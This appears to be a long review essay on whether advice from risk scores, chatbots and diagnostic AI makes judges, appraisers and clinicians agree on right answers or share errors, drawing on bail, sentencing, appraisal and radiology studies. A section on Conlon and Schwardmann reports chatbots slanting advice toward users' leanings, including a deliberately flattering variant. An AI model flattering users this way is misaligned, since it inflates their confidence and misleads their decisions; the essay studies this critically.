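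Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, came closer to isolating the influence of advice. Before June 2011, Kentucky judges could already hear whether a defendant's risk level was low, moderate or high. A reform that month added a recommendation not to require money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. It added none for high-risk defendants, so Albright used them as a comparison group. Across about 131,000 cases, the share of decisions that did not require money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from about 31% before the reform, by 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group.

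The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which Albright estimates they had been doing in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself raised such decisions by 30–40% among defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. In one version of the estimate, this is a rise of 6.2 percentage points from a base of 16%.

The 15-point increase in bail without money is much larger than the four-point rise in releases, probably in part because many people who would have had to pay bail would have paid it and gone home anyway. But the increase is still evidence against a strong version of the second view, that judges decide as they would have without the tool.

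The average change of about 15 points also doesn't show whether judges became more alike. Every judge may have moved by about that much, or half may have moved by 30 points and the rest not at all. The second pattern would have opened a 30-point gap between judges who had previously agreed. Some widening is plausible in Kentucky because the recommendation was far from existing practice. It favoured bail without money in 90% of cases, while judges had been granting it in 32%.

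### Why judges follow some recommendations and ignore others

Albright explains the Kentucky result by the consequences judges face when a decision goes wrong. The public can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody can see it when a judge detains someone who would have done no harm. A recommendation to release lets the judge share the blame with whoever designed it. If the recommendation affected judges only by informing them about risk, it should have changed little, because they already had the risk level in most cases. Yet bail without money also rose by about 15 points for people facing minor charges with no risk factors, whose low risk was already obvious.

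This weakens the second view's claim that people who answer for their decisions will think for themselves, because accountability can also make it safer to follow advice. A judge who departs from a harsh recommendation may be more open to criticism than if there had been no recommendation. Albright gives the example of a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed someone. Critics complained, among other things, that the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. When every judge in a court can defend a decision by pointing to the same recommendation, accountability may push their decisions in the same direction.

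The pressure depends on whom judges answer to. Kentucky elects its judges, and Stevenson and Doleac argue that voters punish leniency more readily than excessive detention. They contrast Kentucky with New Jersey, where governors appoint judges and two successive governors supported a bail reform that included a risk score. Jail populations fell sharply after the reform, but New Jersey changed other parts of its bail system at the same time, so the contrast is only suggestive.

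Some judges use the score to justify decisions they would defend on other grounds too. Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts between 2022 and 2023, and found that they invoked risk scores selectively, to make restrictive decisions look legitimate. This helped them work through heavy caseloads quickly, reconcile public safety with the legal duty to impose the fewest restrictions, and withstand public scrutiny. If a judge cites a score only when it supports her decision, the court record will overstate the score's influence and won't show how often she saw a score and disregarded it.

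Judges in Pennsylvania mostly ignored a sentencing tool that the state introduced in 2020. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 judges and other officials. Only two of the 15 judges said they consulted the tool regularly, and neither could remember a case in which it had affected their decision. The state's sentencing commission also found no resulting change in the behaviour the tool was meant to influence.

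The reasons had little to do with careful evaluation of the tool's predictions. Years of public criticism had led the commission to remove the score from what judges saw. For both low-risk and high-risk defendants, the final version printed only the words "Additional Information" on a form, to suggest that the judge order a background report. But judges already had settled habits about when to order these reports, and nearly half did not find the reports useful. Several did not know where on the form the recommendation appeared, and one phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check that the tool was in use.

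Broader objections to risk scores were usually secondary. About half of the judges worried that a formula would leave out the defendant's humanity. Others feared racial bias or trusted their own experience more, and one told Pruss that they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot". Yet most accepted the need for consistent sentences, and many wanted more data, such as how different sentences affect reoffending. Seven of the 15 said they sentenced better than other judges.

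The Pennsylvania tool cannot have made these judges' errors more alike, because they did not use it. But this only weakly supports the second view, because the judges did not examine the advice and reject it when it was wrong. They might respond differently to advice that was easy to find and answered a question they had.

### Whether overrides correct the tool's mistakes

A judge can improve on a risk score only by overriding it in the right cases. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested how well judges do this in a large city on the American East Coast. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 70% of defendants, for example, they compared her decisions with releasing the 70% who had the lowest scores. This separates a judge's skill at predicting misconduct from her leniency.

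To make the comparison, Angelova and colleagues had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. They relied on the court assigning cases to judges almost at random, so that strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The outcomes of defendants released by lenient judges help show how those detained by strict judges would have behaved.

Most overrides made decisions worse. At the judges' existing release rates, overrides raised the share of defendants who missed court or were arrested again by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than chance. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm. The sample included only 62 judges, according to *Man and machine*.

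Both groups of judges had information that the algorithm lacked, but the successful judges used it better. They did not override the algorithm more often than the less successful judges, and the defendants in both groups' overrides looked similar in the court's data. In a survey, the successful judges attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and money problems, while the less successful judges attached more to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which did little to predict misconduct. They became more likely to detain low-risk people after handling a case in which a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

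*Man and machine* reviews older research that supports the same conclusion. Judges say they weigh many factors when setting bail, but one study found that they relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In an experiment, a rule with only two factors best described the decisions of about three quarters of participants. Judges may therefore leave much of their extra information unused, and some already followed a form of shared advice before they had risk scores.

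Judges can also override a tool often and still make highly correlated errors. Suppose a tool is wrong in 20 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and two judges each override it 30 times, choosing no better than chance. Each judge corrects 6 of the tool's 20 errors but reverses 24 correct recommendations, and so is wrong in 14 + 24 = 38 cases. If the judges choose their overrides independently, they are both wrong in about 17 cases. If they override the same 30 cases, perhaps because both distrust people from other states, they are both wrong in all 38, and neither can catch any of the other's errors.

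The first case is not a success either, because random overrides make the judges' errors less alike by adding new ones. The second judge catches 21 of the first judge's 38 errors, but each judge would have made only 20 errors by always following the tool.

Several studies suggest that judges override a tool's recommendations for shared reasons. Anwar and colleagues found that judges often departed from recommendations because they penalised criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more than the tool did. Judges who followed release recommendations at a high rate released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed them at a low rate. Yet the defendants who came before the two groups reoffended at the same rate, so the stricter judges' overrides brought no measurable gain in public safety.

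Judges can also depart from a tool in similar ways because of a defendant's race. Pruss cites research in which Kentucky judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. *Man and machine* reports that in Virginia, judges' departures from the tool led to longer sentences for Black defendants. If many judges depart in the same direction for the same kind of defendant, a second judge is likely to repeat the first one's mistake, even though both rejected the tool's advice.

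But some shared departures from a tool's advice are improvements. Pruss also notes that Virginia's tool counted youth as a sign of risk, so following it would have lengthened young people's sentences. Judges systematically departed from it and so avoided some of that harm. Judges who consider youth a reason for mercy are not making a prediction error, since a sentence serves purposes other than preventing new crimes.

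### Whether judges became more alike

Most of this research measures how often judges comply with a tool, or how average outcomes change. Few studies, if any, compare how much judges differ from one another before and after a court adopts a risk score. The figures for Kentucky and Virginia describe the spread after adoption, so they show that judges still differed with the tools in place, but not whether they had differed more or less before.

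*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggests how researchers could fill this gap. It analysed 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. In cases with similar recorded facts, decisions by the same magistrate agreed about 76% of the time, while decisions by different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. This 21-point difference roughly measures how much the outcome depends on who hears the case. If the difference shrank after a court introduced a risk score, but not in comparable courts without one, that would be good evidence of convergence.

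The measure is imperfect because cases with similar records can differ in ways the records don't show, such as how violent an assault was. Manchanda and colleagues examined 100 decisions that their models could not explain and traced all of them to recording errors, charges in other counties or details missing from the data. They excluded such cases, about 18% of the total, before comparing the magistrates.

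Measuring shared errors would take an experiment, because normally only one judge makes a given bail decision. Researchers could give several judges the same case files, with and without a risk score, and choose files of defendants who had been released, so that the outcomes were known. Such a study would lack the pressure of a real hearing, and it could not cover the defendants whom judges thought too dangerous to release.

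### Simple scores and stronger systems

Risk scores may have a limited effect on judges because the tools offer little. Most add up points for a short list of facts, many of which the judge can already see. *Man and machine* cites a review of six pretrial tools with accuracy scores between 0.64 and 0.73. These scores give the probability that a tool rates a person who went on to miss court or offend as riskier than one who did not, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It may be reasonable for an experienced judge to give such a tool little weight.

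A stronger system would give judges better reasons to follow it. *Man and machine* describes a study by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), who trained a machine-learning model on bail cases. In simulations, following the model would have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. The study also found that judges tended to share a mistake, treating high-risk people too leniently when the current charge was minor and low-risk people too harshly when it was serious. If such a model replaced a simple score, more judges might follow it and some of their shared errors might disappear, but the model's own errors would then affect more decisions.

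Newer systems can also use information that only the judge could use before. A language model can read the police officer's statement and the lawyers' arguments, and a judge who asks one to help draft a ruling receives reasons as well as a conclusion. In the experiment with health statements, advice with a plausible explanation changed majority opinion, while a verdict without one did not. Albright's explanation of the Kentucky results also suggests that judges would be more likely to follow a system with a strong record, because departing from its advice would be harder to defend.

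A more advanced system does not always give better advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* also tested a large language model on the Dane County cases, and the model's decisions were less accurate than the judge's. That result dates from 2024 and may not hold for current models. Even a more accurate system would not remove some of the obstacles in Pennsylvania, because judges cannot follow a recommendation if they do not know where to find it.

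## The case that agreement is usually a gain

In Kentucky, defendants with similar risk scores had very different chances of release without money bail, depending on the judge. Such differences are a sign that judges think for themselves on the second view of shared advice, but on the third view they are mostly error and unfairness, so advice that reduces them is welcome.

### The noise argument

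*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) gives the best-known statement of the third view. It begins with similar cases that are treated differently. Two doctors in the same city give identical patients different diagnoses, two judges in the same courthouse give different sentences for the same crime, and food inspectors rate indistinguishable restaurants differently. The same person may also decide differently in the morning than in the afternoon. When two diagnoses of identical patients conflict, at least one is wrong. The law treats people unequally if it gives them different sentences for the same crime, whichever sentence was right.

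The differences can be large. Next Big Idea Club's summary of *Noise* describes a sentencing study in which the average sentence was seven years, but the sentences of two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

*How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, explains the book's three kinds of noise. Level noise means that some people are harsher or more generous than others on average. Pattern noise means that people respond differently to particular cases, as when two underwriters recommend different prices for the same insurance policy. Occasion noise is variation within one person, as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

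Such errors add up rather than cancel out, according to getAbstract's summary of the book. If one underwriter sets a premium too high and loses the customer, and another sets one too low and loses the insurer money, the average premium may be right, but the insurer is worse off from both mistakes. Independent errors cancel only when several people judge the same case and someone combines their answers. One person usually sets a premium or passes a sentence, so the earlier result that shared advice can harm large panels does not apply to those decisions.

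Kahneman and other co-authors proposed three remedies in an earlier article, which Grgić-Hlača and colleagues summarise. The most radical is to let algorithms make the decisions, with people keeping ultimate control. A milder one is to give people algorithmic advice and, where the algorithm is accurate enough, discourage them from overruling it. The mildest is to have everyone gather and combine information in the same way, which can reduce noise without giving everyone the same answer.

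### Agreeing on the right answer or on the advice

Every judgment contains some error, part of it bias and part of it noise, according to a passage from the book on Character Lab's *Noise* page. When several people judge the same case, bias is the error of their average judgment and noise is their variation around that average. If b is the bias and v is the variance of their judgments, then:

average squared error = b² + v

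If everyone moves a fraction w of the way toward advice whose own error is a, this becomes:

average squared error = [(1 − w)b + wa]² + (1 − w)²v

The second term, the noise, shrinks whether the advice is right or wrong, but the first term, the bias, may shrink or grow. In the table, four appraisers value a flat worth $1 million, and each moves halfway toward the advice. All figures are in thousands of dollars.

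| | No advice | Advice of 1,000 (correct) | Advice of 1,300 | Advice of 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final estimates | 700, 900, 1,100, 1,300 | 850, 950, 1,050, 1,150 | 1,000, 1,100, 1,200, 1,300 | 1,100, 1,200, 1,300, 1,400 |
| Gap between highest and lowest | 600 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Average estimate | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,150 | 1,250 |
| Typical error (square root of the average squared error) | 224 | 112 | 187 | 274 |

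The appraisers agree equally well in all three columns with advice, so their agreement does not show whether they have converged on the right answer. This matters in practice because noise is much easier to measure than error. An organisation can measure noise by giving several employees the same files and comparing their answers, without knowing the right ones. If it did this before and after introducing an AI system, it would find the same improvement in agreement in all three cases, even though the worst advice raised the typical error from $224,000 to $274,000.

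Some figures in the table also support the third view. Advice that is $300,000 too high still lowers the typical error, from $224,000 to $187,000. When unaided judgments have no bias, advice reduces the average squared error as long as a² is below v(2 − w)/w. At a weight of 0.5, the advice can be wrong by up to about 1.7 times the standard deviation of people's unaided estimates, or $387,000 here. Where people vary widely, even rather poor advice therefore makes the typical person more accurate. But such advice harms anyone who relies on combining their judgments. With advice $300,000 too high, the average of the four estimates goes from exactly right to $150,000 too high, and no estimate is left below the true value to offset the others.

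### The apartment-price experiment

The apartment-price experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also compared machine advice with other ways of making people more consistent. Participants first practised on ten apartments, learning the true price after each guess. After pricing the 30 apartments in the experiment, they reviewed their estimates in one of five ways.

A model trained on other people's comparisons predicted which apartment in each pair most people would think more expensive. In two groups, participants whose prices implied the opposite order saw the two apartments side by side and could change either price. One of these groups also saw the model's prediction.

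| How people reviewed their estimates | Average move toward the true price | Average move toward the average estimate of all participants |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, no advice | $7,600 | $2,300 |
| Random pairs | $400 | −$7,800 |
| Selected pairs | $33,100 | $26,500 |
| Selected pairs, with the majority's order shown | $28,100 | $26,300 |
| One at a time, with a model's price prediction | $104,900 | $122,200 |

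The first two methods brought no reliable improvement. Compared with reviewing one at a time without advice, the price predictions improved accuracy by 0.53 standard deviations and consistency by 0.70. Selected pairs improved both by 0.15.

This comparison somewhat understates what the pairs can do. People who reviewed pairs might see one apartment three times and another not at all, so they could not correct every estimate. For the apartments they did see, they changed their estimates by about $206,000 on average, compared with $179,000 for people with price predictions. The price predictions and both versions of the selected pairs also each cut the share of apartment pairs that people ranked in the wrong order by about five percentage points.

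Some of the convergence was clearly toward the truth. Participants had tended to price the apartments too low, and across all five groups this shared bias was smaller after the review. But people also took on the model's errors. They moved 65% of their estimates toward its prediction, and nearly half of those, about 31% of all estimates in this group, ended up matching it exactly. This copying may help explain why the price predictions improved consistency more than accuracy, while selected pairs did the reverse.

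The selected pairs gave people no common price to copy, but pushed everyone toward the majority's ranking. Participants weren't told that ranking, yet they revised 69% of the pairs toward it. The model's predicted order matched the true order of prices in 88.5% of pairs. It matched more often in the pairs where the model was most confident, which participants saw first. Where the predicted order was wrong, the method could lead someone who was right to join the majority in a mistake.

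The gains also depended on good advice. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues ran a pilot study in which people predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend, with advice that was right only 58% of the time. The advice made people agree more on some cases and less on others, with no significant effect overall. Agreement typically fell where people had first predicted correctly and wrong advice then led some of them to switch.

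The participants in the apartment study were not property professionals, and Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest that the task may have been in a "sweet spot" between too easy and too difficult. Experts might have made less noisy judgments to begin with and had less to learn from the model.

### Chatbot advice for people with opposite leanings

Conlon and Schwardmann studied a much wider range of decisions, and their results challenge the common fear that flattering chatbots make people disagree more. Each participant faced ten of the 30 tasks and began each by saying which way they were leaning. They then decided without help, talked for about three minutes with a chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT, or talked with a more flattering version instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. Each participant experienced all three conditions on different tasks.

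Without a chatbot, people with opposite leanings made choices 1.03 standard deviations apart on average. The ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The two groups moved about equally far, even though 62% of the considerations the chatbot raised supported the user's leaning.

The estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, although the evidence for any single task was usually weak. Most of the researchers surveyed had expected the gap to widen, but their predictions were for a slightly different measure, which for three yes-or-no tasks used people's certainty instead of their choices. The gap narrowed by 0.13 on that measure.

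Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people extract information from the chatbot and discount its flattery. Suppose the right answer is 50, and one person guesses 60 while another guesses 40. The chatbot's underlying estimate is 56, but its answers lean 4 points towards each user's own guess, so the first person is told 60 and the second 52. If both users expect this slant and correct for it, each recovers the estimate of 56. If they then average it with their own guesses, they end up at 58 and 48, and the gap between them falls from 20 to 10.

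Extra flattery matters only if users do not expect it. If the slant is 9 points but users still correct for only 4, they infer estimates of 61 and 51 and end up at 60.5 and 45.5, so the gap between them shrinks only to 15.

The more flattering chatbot had this kind of effect. Supporting considerations rose to 77% of the total, and the gap between people's choices narrowed by only 0.03 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. People with opposite leanings also moved 0.12 standard deviations further apart in how confident they were that the right answer lay on their own side. The improvement in accuracy on tasks with right answers became smaller and less certain.

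Other results fit the explanation. The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.26 among people who used AI at least weekly and by 0.10 among the rest, perhaps because regular users had learned to expect flattery. Choices also converged more when the chatbot stated more facts or when, on tasks with right answers, it mentioned a number close to the correct one. These are correlations, so other differences between the people or the conversations could explain them.

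The participants' chatbots ran on GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, which are no longer the newest models. But Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the experiment's opening messages to 102 other models, including those behind the leading consumer chatbots as of September 2026. None of these models was as flattering as the more flattering version of the experiment's chatbot, and the researchers found no trend toward greater flattery since 2024.

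In the numerical example, both users become more accurate, as their errors fall from 10 each to 8 and 2. But each has taken on half of the chatbot's six-point error, so their average moves from the correct value of 50 to 53. In the experiment, people seem to have given the chatbot's information only modest weight. If they discounted the flattery correctly, a gap that shrinks by a fifth implies a weight of about 0.2.

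The gap is also a poor measure of how much individuals differ, because it compares the averages of two groups. If the groups were equal in size and the variation within each stayed the same, narrowing the gap from 1.03 to 0.81 standard deviations would reduce the total variance of choices by only about 10%. People within each group may also have become more or less alike, which the gap does not measure.

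To measure error correlation, researchers would have to compare different people's errors on the same task, with and without the chatbot. Conversations in which the chatbot gave a wrong number would be especially useful, because people who converged on that number would be making the same mistake.

### Where no answer is correct

Twenty-three of the 30 tasks had no objectively correct answer. If generous people and people who prefer to keep their money end up giving similar amounts to a stranger, nobody can score the result as more accurate. They may have thought of considerations they had missed, or just adopted the chatbot's preferences.

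We can't tell which of these happened from people's confidence. On these 23 tasks, participants were 0.13 standard deviations more certain that they had made the best decision for themselves after talking with the ordinary chatbot. But the more flattering chatbot raised their certainty by 0.20 standard deviations, although it offered fewer facts.

The noise argument does not cover all such differences. Econlib quotes the book's definition of noise within an organisation as "unwanted variability in judgments that should ideally be identical". Someone must decide which judgments should be identical before calling their variation noise. There is a strong case that criminal sentences should be identical in like cases, even if no number of years is correct, because defendants are entitled to equal treatment. Agreement then has value apart from any gain in accuracy. But this value is limited, because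 judges who all follow the same unjust recommendation also treat like cases alike.

Some variation reflects differences that people have reason to keep. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues note that moral judgments vary with political views, gender and life experience, and that methods for reducing inconsistency may steer minorities toward the majority's position. A legislature that sets a sentencing guideline also reduces variation, but it acts openly and voters can hold it responsible. When judges reach more similar judgments because they consult the same AI system, its developer may have settled a contested question of values without anyone deciding that it should.

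### Advice with the opposite bias

If people share a bias, the advice that most reduces their average squared error may not be the most accurate. If their bias is b, the advice's error is a, and they give the advice a weight of w, their bias after advice is (1 − w)b + wa. This is zero when the advice errs in the opposite direction by b(1 − w)/w. At a weight of 0.5, the advice's error has to be the same size as their original bias.

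Suppose the four appraisers shared a tendency to undervalue flats, and priced the $1 million flat at $500,000, $700,000, $900,000 and $1.1 million. Their average is $200,000 too low. If they move halfway toward correct advice, their average is still $100,000 too low. If they instead move halfway toward biased advice of $1.2 million, their average is exactly right, and their typical error is $112,000, compared with $150,000 after the correct advice.

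Shirasuna, Honda and Kagawa, in *Effective but untrustworthy* (2025), tested this idea with 512 people in Japan. Participants saw images made of dark and light tiles, which stood for a patient's cells, and had to call an image positive if more than half of it was dark. They judged 82 images alone, then with an AI's verdict beside each one, and then alone again. Most were initially biased toward calling images positive. Participants were in five groups, which received advice from AIs that switched from negative to positive at different proportions of dark tiles. The table shows accuracy on difficult images, which were 43% to 53% dark.

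| Share of dark tiles above which the AI said positive | Point at which people switched to positive, with advice | Accuracy with advice |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (strong bias in the same direction as people's) | 44.3% | 51.3% |
| 45% (moderate bias in the same direction) | 46.2% | 61.5% |
| 50% (accurate) | 48.0% | 75.7% |
| 55% (moderate bias in the opposite direction) | 49.4% | 73.8% |
| 60% (strong bias in the opposite direction) | 49.2% | 70.2% |

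When advice had a moderate bias opposite to their own, people's switching point came closest to the correct 50%, and they were almost as accurate as people with perfect advice. Advice that shared their bias made them worse than they had been alone. When participants judged the images again without AI, those who had seen advice with the moderate opposite bias were right 72.3% of the time, compared with 70.7% for those who had seen accurate advice. That difference is small, and the test came immediately afterwards.

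However, the choice of difficult images favoured the AI with the opposite bias. That AI, which labelled images positive only above 55%, labelled all of these negative and was right about seven in ten of them. The AI that switched at 45% was right about little more than half. Some of the difference between the groups therefore came from the accuracy of their advice on these images, not from biases cancelling out. Shirasuna and colleagues also measured only individual judgments. The benefit to a group is an inference, based on the fact that averaging members' judgments cannot remove a bias that most of them share.

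This method would be hard to use deliberately, because designers would need to know the direction and size of people's bias and how much weight people would give the advice. In simulations by Shirasuna and colleagues, people with firm beliefs hardly changed their judgments, so advice with a moderate opposite bias could not correct them. Anyone already biased in the same direction as the advice would become less accurate. If Conlon and Schwardmann are right that people learn to discount a slant they expect, the correction might also stop working once users knew about it.

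People may not want such advice either. In all four groups with biased AIs, participants gave higher trust ratings to an AI whose bias matched their own, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5. If people choose their own adviser, many may pick one that strengthens an error they already share with their colleagues.

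## Whether clinicians with decision support are right together or wrong together

In medicine, a biopsy, a later scan or a panel of specialists can often establish the right answer, so researchers can check whether clinicians who agree with each other more often when using AI support are right or wrong together. Most of the evidence comes from radiologists, because several of them can read the same image with and without AI.

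### Agreement with and without AI

Agreement rose sharply with AI in a study of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a genetic condition that makes bones break easily. Repeated breaks change how the bones look, so doctors can easily miss a new one. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues, 2025), seven British radiologists looked for fractures in 336 X-ray images from 48 patients, first without AI and then, eight weeks later, with a commercial tool that draws boxes around suspected fractures. For whole examinations, which usually contained several images, agreement (kappa) rose from 0.52 to 0.74 and average accuracy from 83.4% to 90.7%.

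The rises were smaller in a Singapore study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025), in which 17 radiologists read mammograms from 500 women, half of whom had cancer. Kappa rose from 0.54 without AI to 0.60 with it among junior residents (doctors in specialist training), from 0.59 to 0.62 among senior residents and from 0.66 to 0.71 among consultants. None of these rises was statistically significant.

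In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, Ponsiglione, Di Costanzo and colleagues (2026) asked six readers to score prostate scans of 100 men for signs of serious cancer. Agreement among the readers did not rise with AI; kappa was 0.584 without it and 0.573 with it.

In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* (Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues, 2025), clinicians set the radiation dose for the rest of a patient's treatment, first alone and then with an AI's recommendation. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in doses that comes from differences between patients rather than between clinicians. Agreement rose from 0.10 to 0.20 for lung cancer and from 0.12 to 0.20 for liver cancer. But the lung figures come from only nine clinicians judging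 eight patients, and the liver figures from eight clinicians judging nine patients, so both are very uncertain. For lung cancer, the uncertainty range is about 0 to 0.43 without AI and 0.04 to 0.58 with it.

Nobody knows which of these doses was right. Niraula and colleagues instead scored each dose by its predicted chance of controlling the tumour without serious side effects. The scores hardly changed on average. The predictions came from the same AI system that recommended the doses, so even a clear improvement would have been weak evidence that patients would do better.

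### Whether the extra agreement was correct

The fracture and mammogram studies report enough to estimate how often two readers make the same mistake. On a yes-or-no question, two readers disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. If two readers have the same error rate, then:

share of cases on which both are wrong = error rate − (disagreement rate / 2)

The disagreement rate can be calculated from kappa and the readers' rates of positive answers. For the fracture examinations, it was about 22.5% without AI and 12.5% with it. The average radiologist was wrong on 16.6% of examinations without AI. Subtracting half the disagreement rate shows that two radiologists were both wrong on about 16.6 − 11.2 = 5.4%. The table applies this calculation to both studies. Each cell gives the figure without AI, then the figure with it.

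| | Kappa | One reader wrong | Both of two readers wrong | Share of one reader's errors that the other repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture examinations | 0.52 → 0.74 | 16.6% → 9.3% | 5.4% → 3.1% | 32% → 33% |
| Mammograms, junior residents | 0.54 → 0.60 | 24.2% → 21.1% | 14% → 12% | 59% → 58% |
| Mammograms, senior residents | 0.59 → 0.62 | 23.9% → 19.6% | 15% → 11% | 64% → 57% |
| Mammograms, consultants | 0.66 → 0.71 | 17.7% → 16.1% | 10% → 9% | 56% → 58% |

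On these estimates, the extra agreement was mostly on right answers. Shared errors fell in every group, by about the same proportion as individual errors. On the fracture examinations, a second radiologist would have caught about two thirds of a colleague's mistakes, with or without AI. The fracture readers' errors became slightly more alike. Their error consistency, which adjusts for the overlap expected by chance, rose from about 0.19 to 0.26, but with only 107 examinations, that change could easily be due to chance.

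In both studies, the readings with AI always came second, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The estimates also average over all cases. If the AI was usually right, it could have reduced shared errors overall while increasing them on the cases it got wrong.

### Why the results differ

One likely reason is timing. In the prostate study, readers scored each scan alone and saw the AI's output immediately afterwards, when they had already committed to an answer. They changed only 35 of 600 scores. Ponsiglione and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study of the same AI platform, in which readers had a break between the two sessions and kappa rose from 0.22 to 0.36 at one threshold for suspicion. That study also used a different version of the scoring system and a different standard for the right answer, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

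The few changes that readers made in the prostate study were not clearly improvements. Five of the 15 cases they moved to a lower category were serious cancers, but only one of the eight they raised from the low-suspicion category was. More changes like these would have made the readers' judgments more alike but not more accurate.

Another reason is how much the AI's mistakes differ from the readers'. The fracture tool alone was right on only 74.8% of examinations, well below the radiologists' average, yet the radiologists improved when they used it. Pauling and colleagues explain that radiologists tended to mark too many fractures and the tool too few, so the tool moderated them. But the tool wrongly marked 31 images, nearly as many as the average radiologist did before seeing its output (about 32). The radiologists' average fell to 14 afterwards, which could happen only if many of the tool's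 false alarms were on different images from theirs. A less accurate adviser can be useful when it makes mistakes on different cases from the people it advises and they can recognise some of those mistakes.

Radiologists also differ in how well they use AI advice. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed chest X-ray readings by 227 radiologists, whose average accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Radiologists who were less accurate alone gained more, as did those whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely. A radiologist who knows which of her judgments are unreliable can defer to the AI on those and keep the rest. Where weaker radiologists gain most, they catch up with the stronger ones, so the group will tend to converge on right answers.

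Two of the nine clinicians who set lung cancer doses never changed one after seeing the AI's recommendation. One of them commented that several trials had shown no benefit from raising the dose, but the same clinician did change two liver cancer doses. Overall, clinicians changed about half of all doses, but they responded to the advice so differently that the group remained far from agreement.

People may also change their minds for better or worse reasons. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents explained why they had changed their mammogram scores after seeing AI output. Some said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and about as many said they trusted it more than their own first judgment. Looking at the image again gives residents a chance to notice that the AI is wrong, but those who simply trust it will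 all repeat its mistake.

### When the advice is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for about 80% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 45.5%. If two inexperienced radiologists are each right on only 20% of the mammograms with wrong suggestions, they must both be wrong on at least 60% of them. The radiologists always saw a suggestion, so the experiment does not show how accurate they would have been without one.

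Later experiments found a sharper difference between beginners and experts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine readers check brain scans from 20 patients for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels that may burst. In half of the scans, the AI had marked at least one aneurysm that was not there. The three novices rated these aneurysms "certainly not present" in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the false marks. The three most experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without AI.

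The novices' suspicions led them to recommend a follow-up MRI scan for 21 of the 30 false findings with AI, compared with 9 without it. But they also found every real aneurysm with AI, compared with 69% without it. Because they tended to follow the AI, the novices were right together about the real aneurysms but also more suspicious together of the false findings.

The study's design encouraged readers to trust the AI. Kim and colleagues first showed them five examples in which it was right, and told them to look at its marks before the original images. Two of the readers also said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding they doubted, because of the legal risk of ignoring it. Albright described similar pressure on judges, and experience may do little to reduce it.

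Residents reacted similarly to written risk estimates. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents descriptions of 15 invented breast cases. Each description included a supposed AI estimate of the cancer risk, which was right for some residents and deliberately wrong for others. Early-stage residents recommended the correct next step 77.3% of the time when the estimates were right and 45.3% when they were wrong. For malignant cases, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Advanced residents, who had all completed training in breast imaging, scored 90.7% with right estimates and 89.3% with wrong ones.

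The advanced residents apparently recognised the wrong estimates, giving them a median confidence rating of 1 on a five-point scale, compared with 3 from the early-stage residents. But the wrong estimates may have been unusually easy to recognise, because about half of all the estimates were wrong and the wrong ones differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points. Even an expert would find it harder to notice the mistakes of a tool that is usually right and makes subtler ones. General training about AI is not a reliable safeguard either. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) notes that wrong advice from a language model still misled physicians who had received such training.

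If experience does protect people, two novices given the same wrong advice are likely to make the same mistake, while an expert paired with a novice has a better chance of catching it. That would favour having the expert judge second, though none of these experiments tested pairs.

In the fracture study, Pauling and colleagues compared the AI's output with the radiologists' first readings, made before they saw that output. At least five of the seven radiologists contradicted the AI in 86 instances, and the radiologists were right in 76 of them. The AI had missed a fracture in 52 of the 76 and raised a false alarm in the other 24. The radiologists therefore knew much that the AI did not, but this comparison doesn't show whether they kept to their own judgment once they saw that the AI disagreed.

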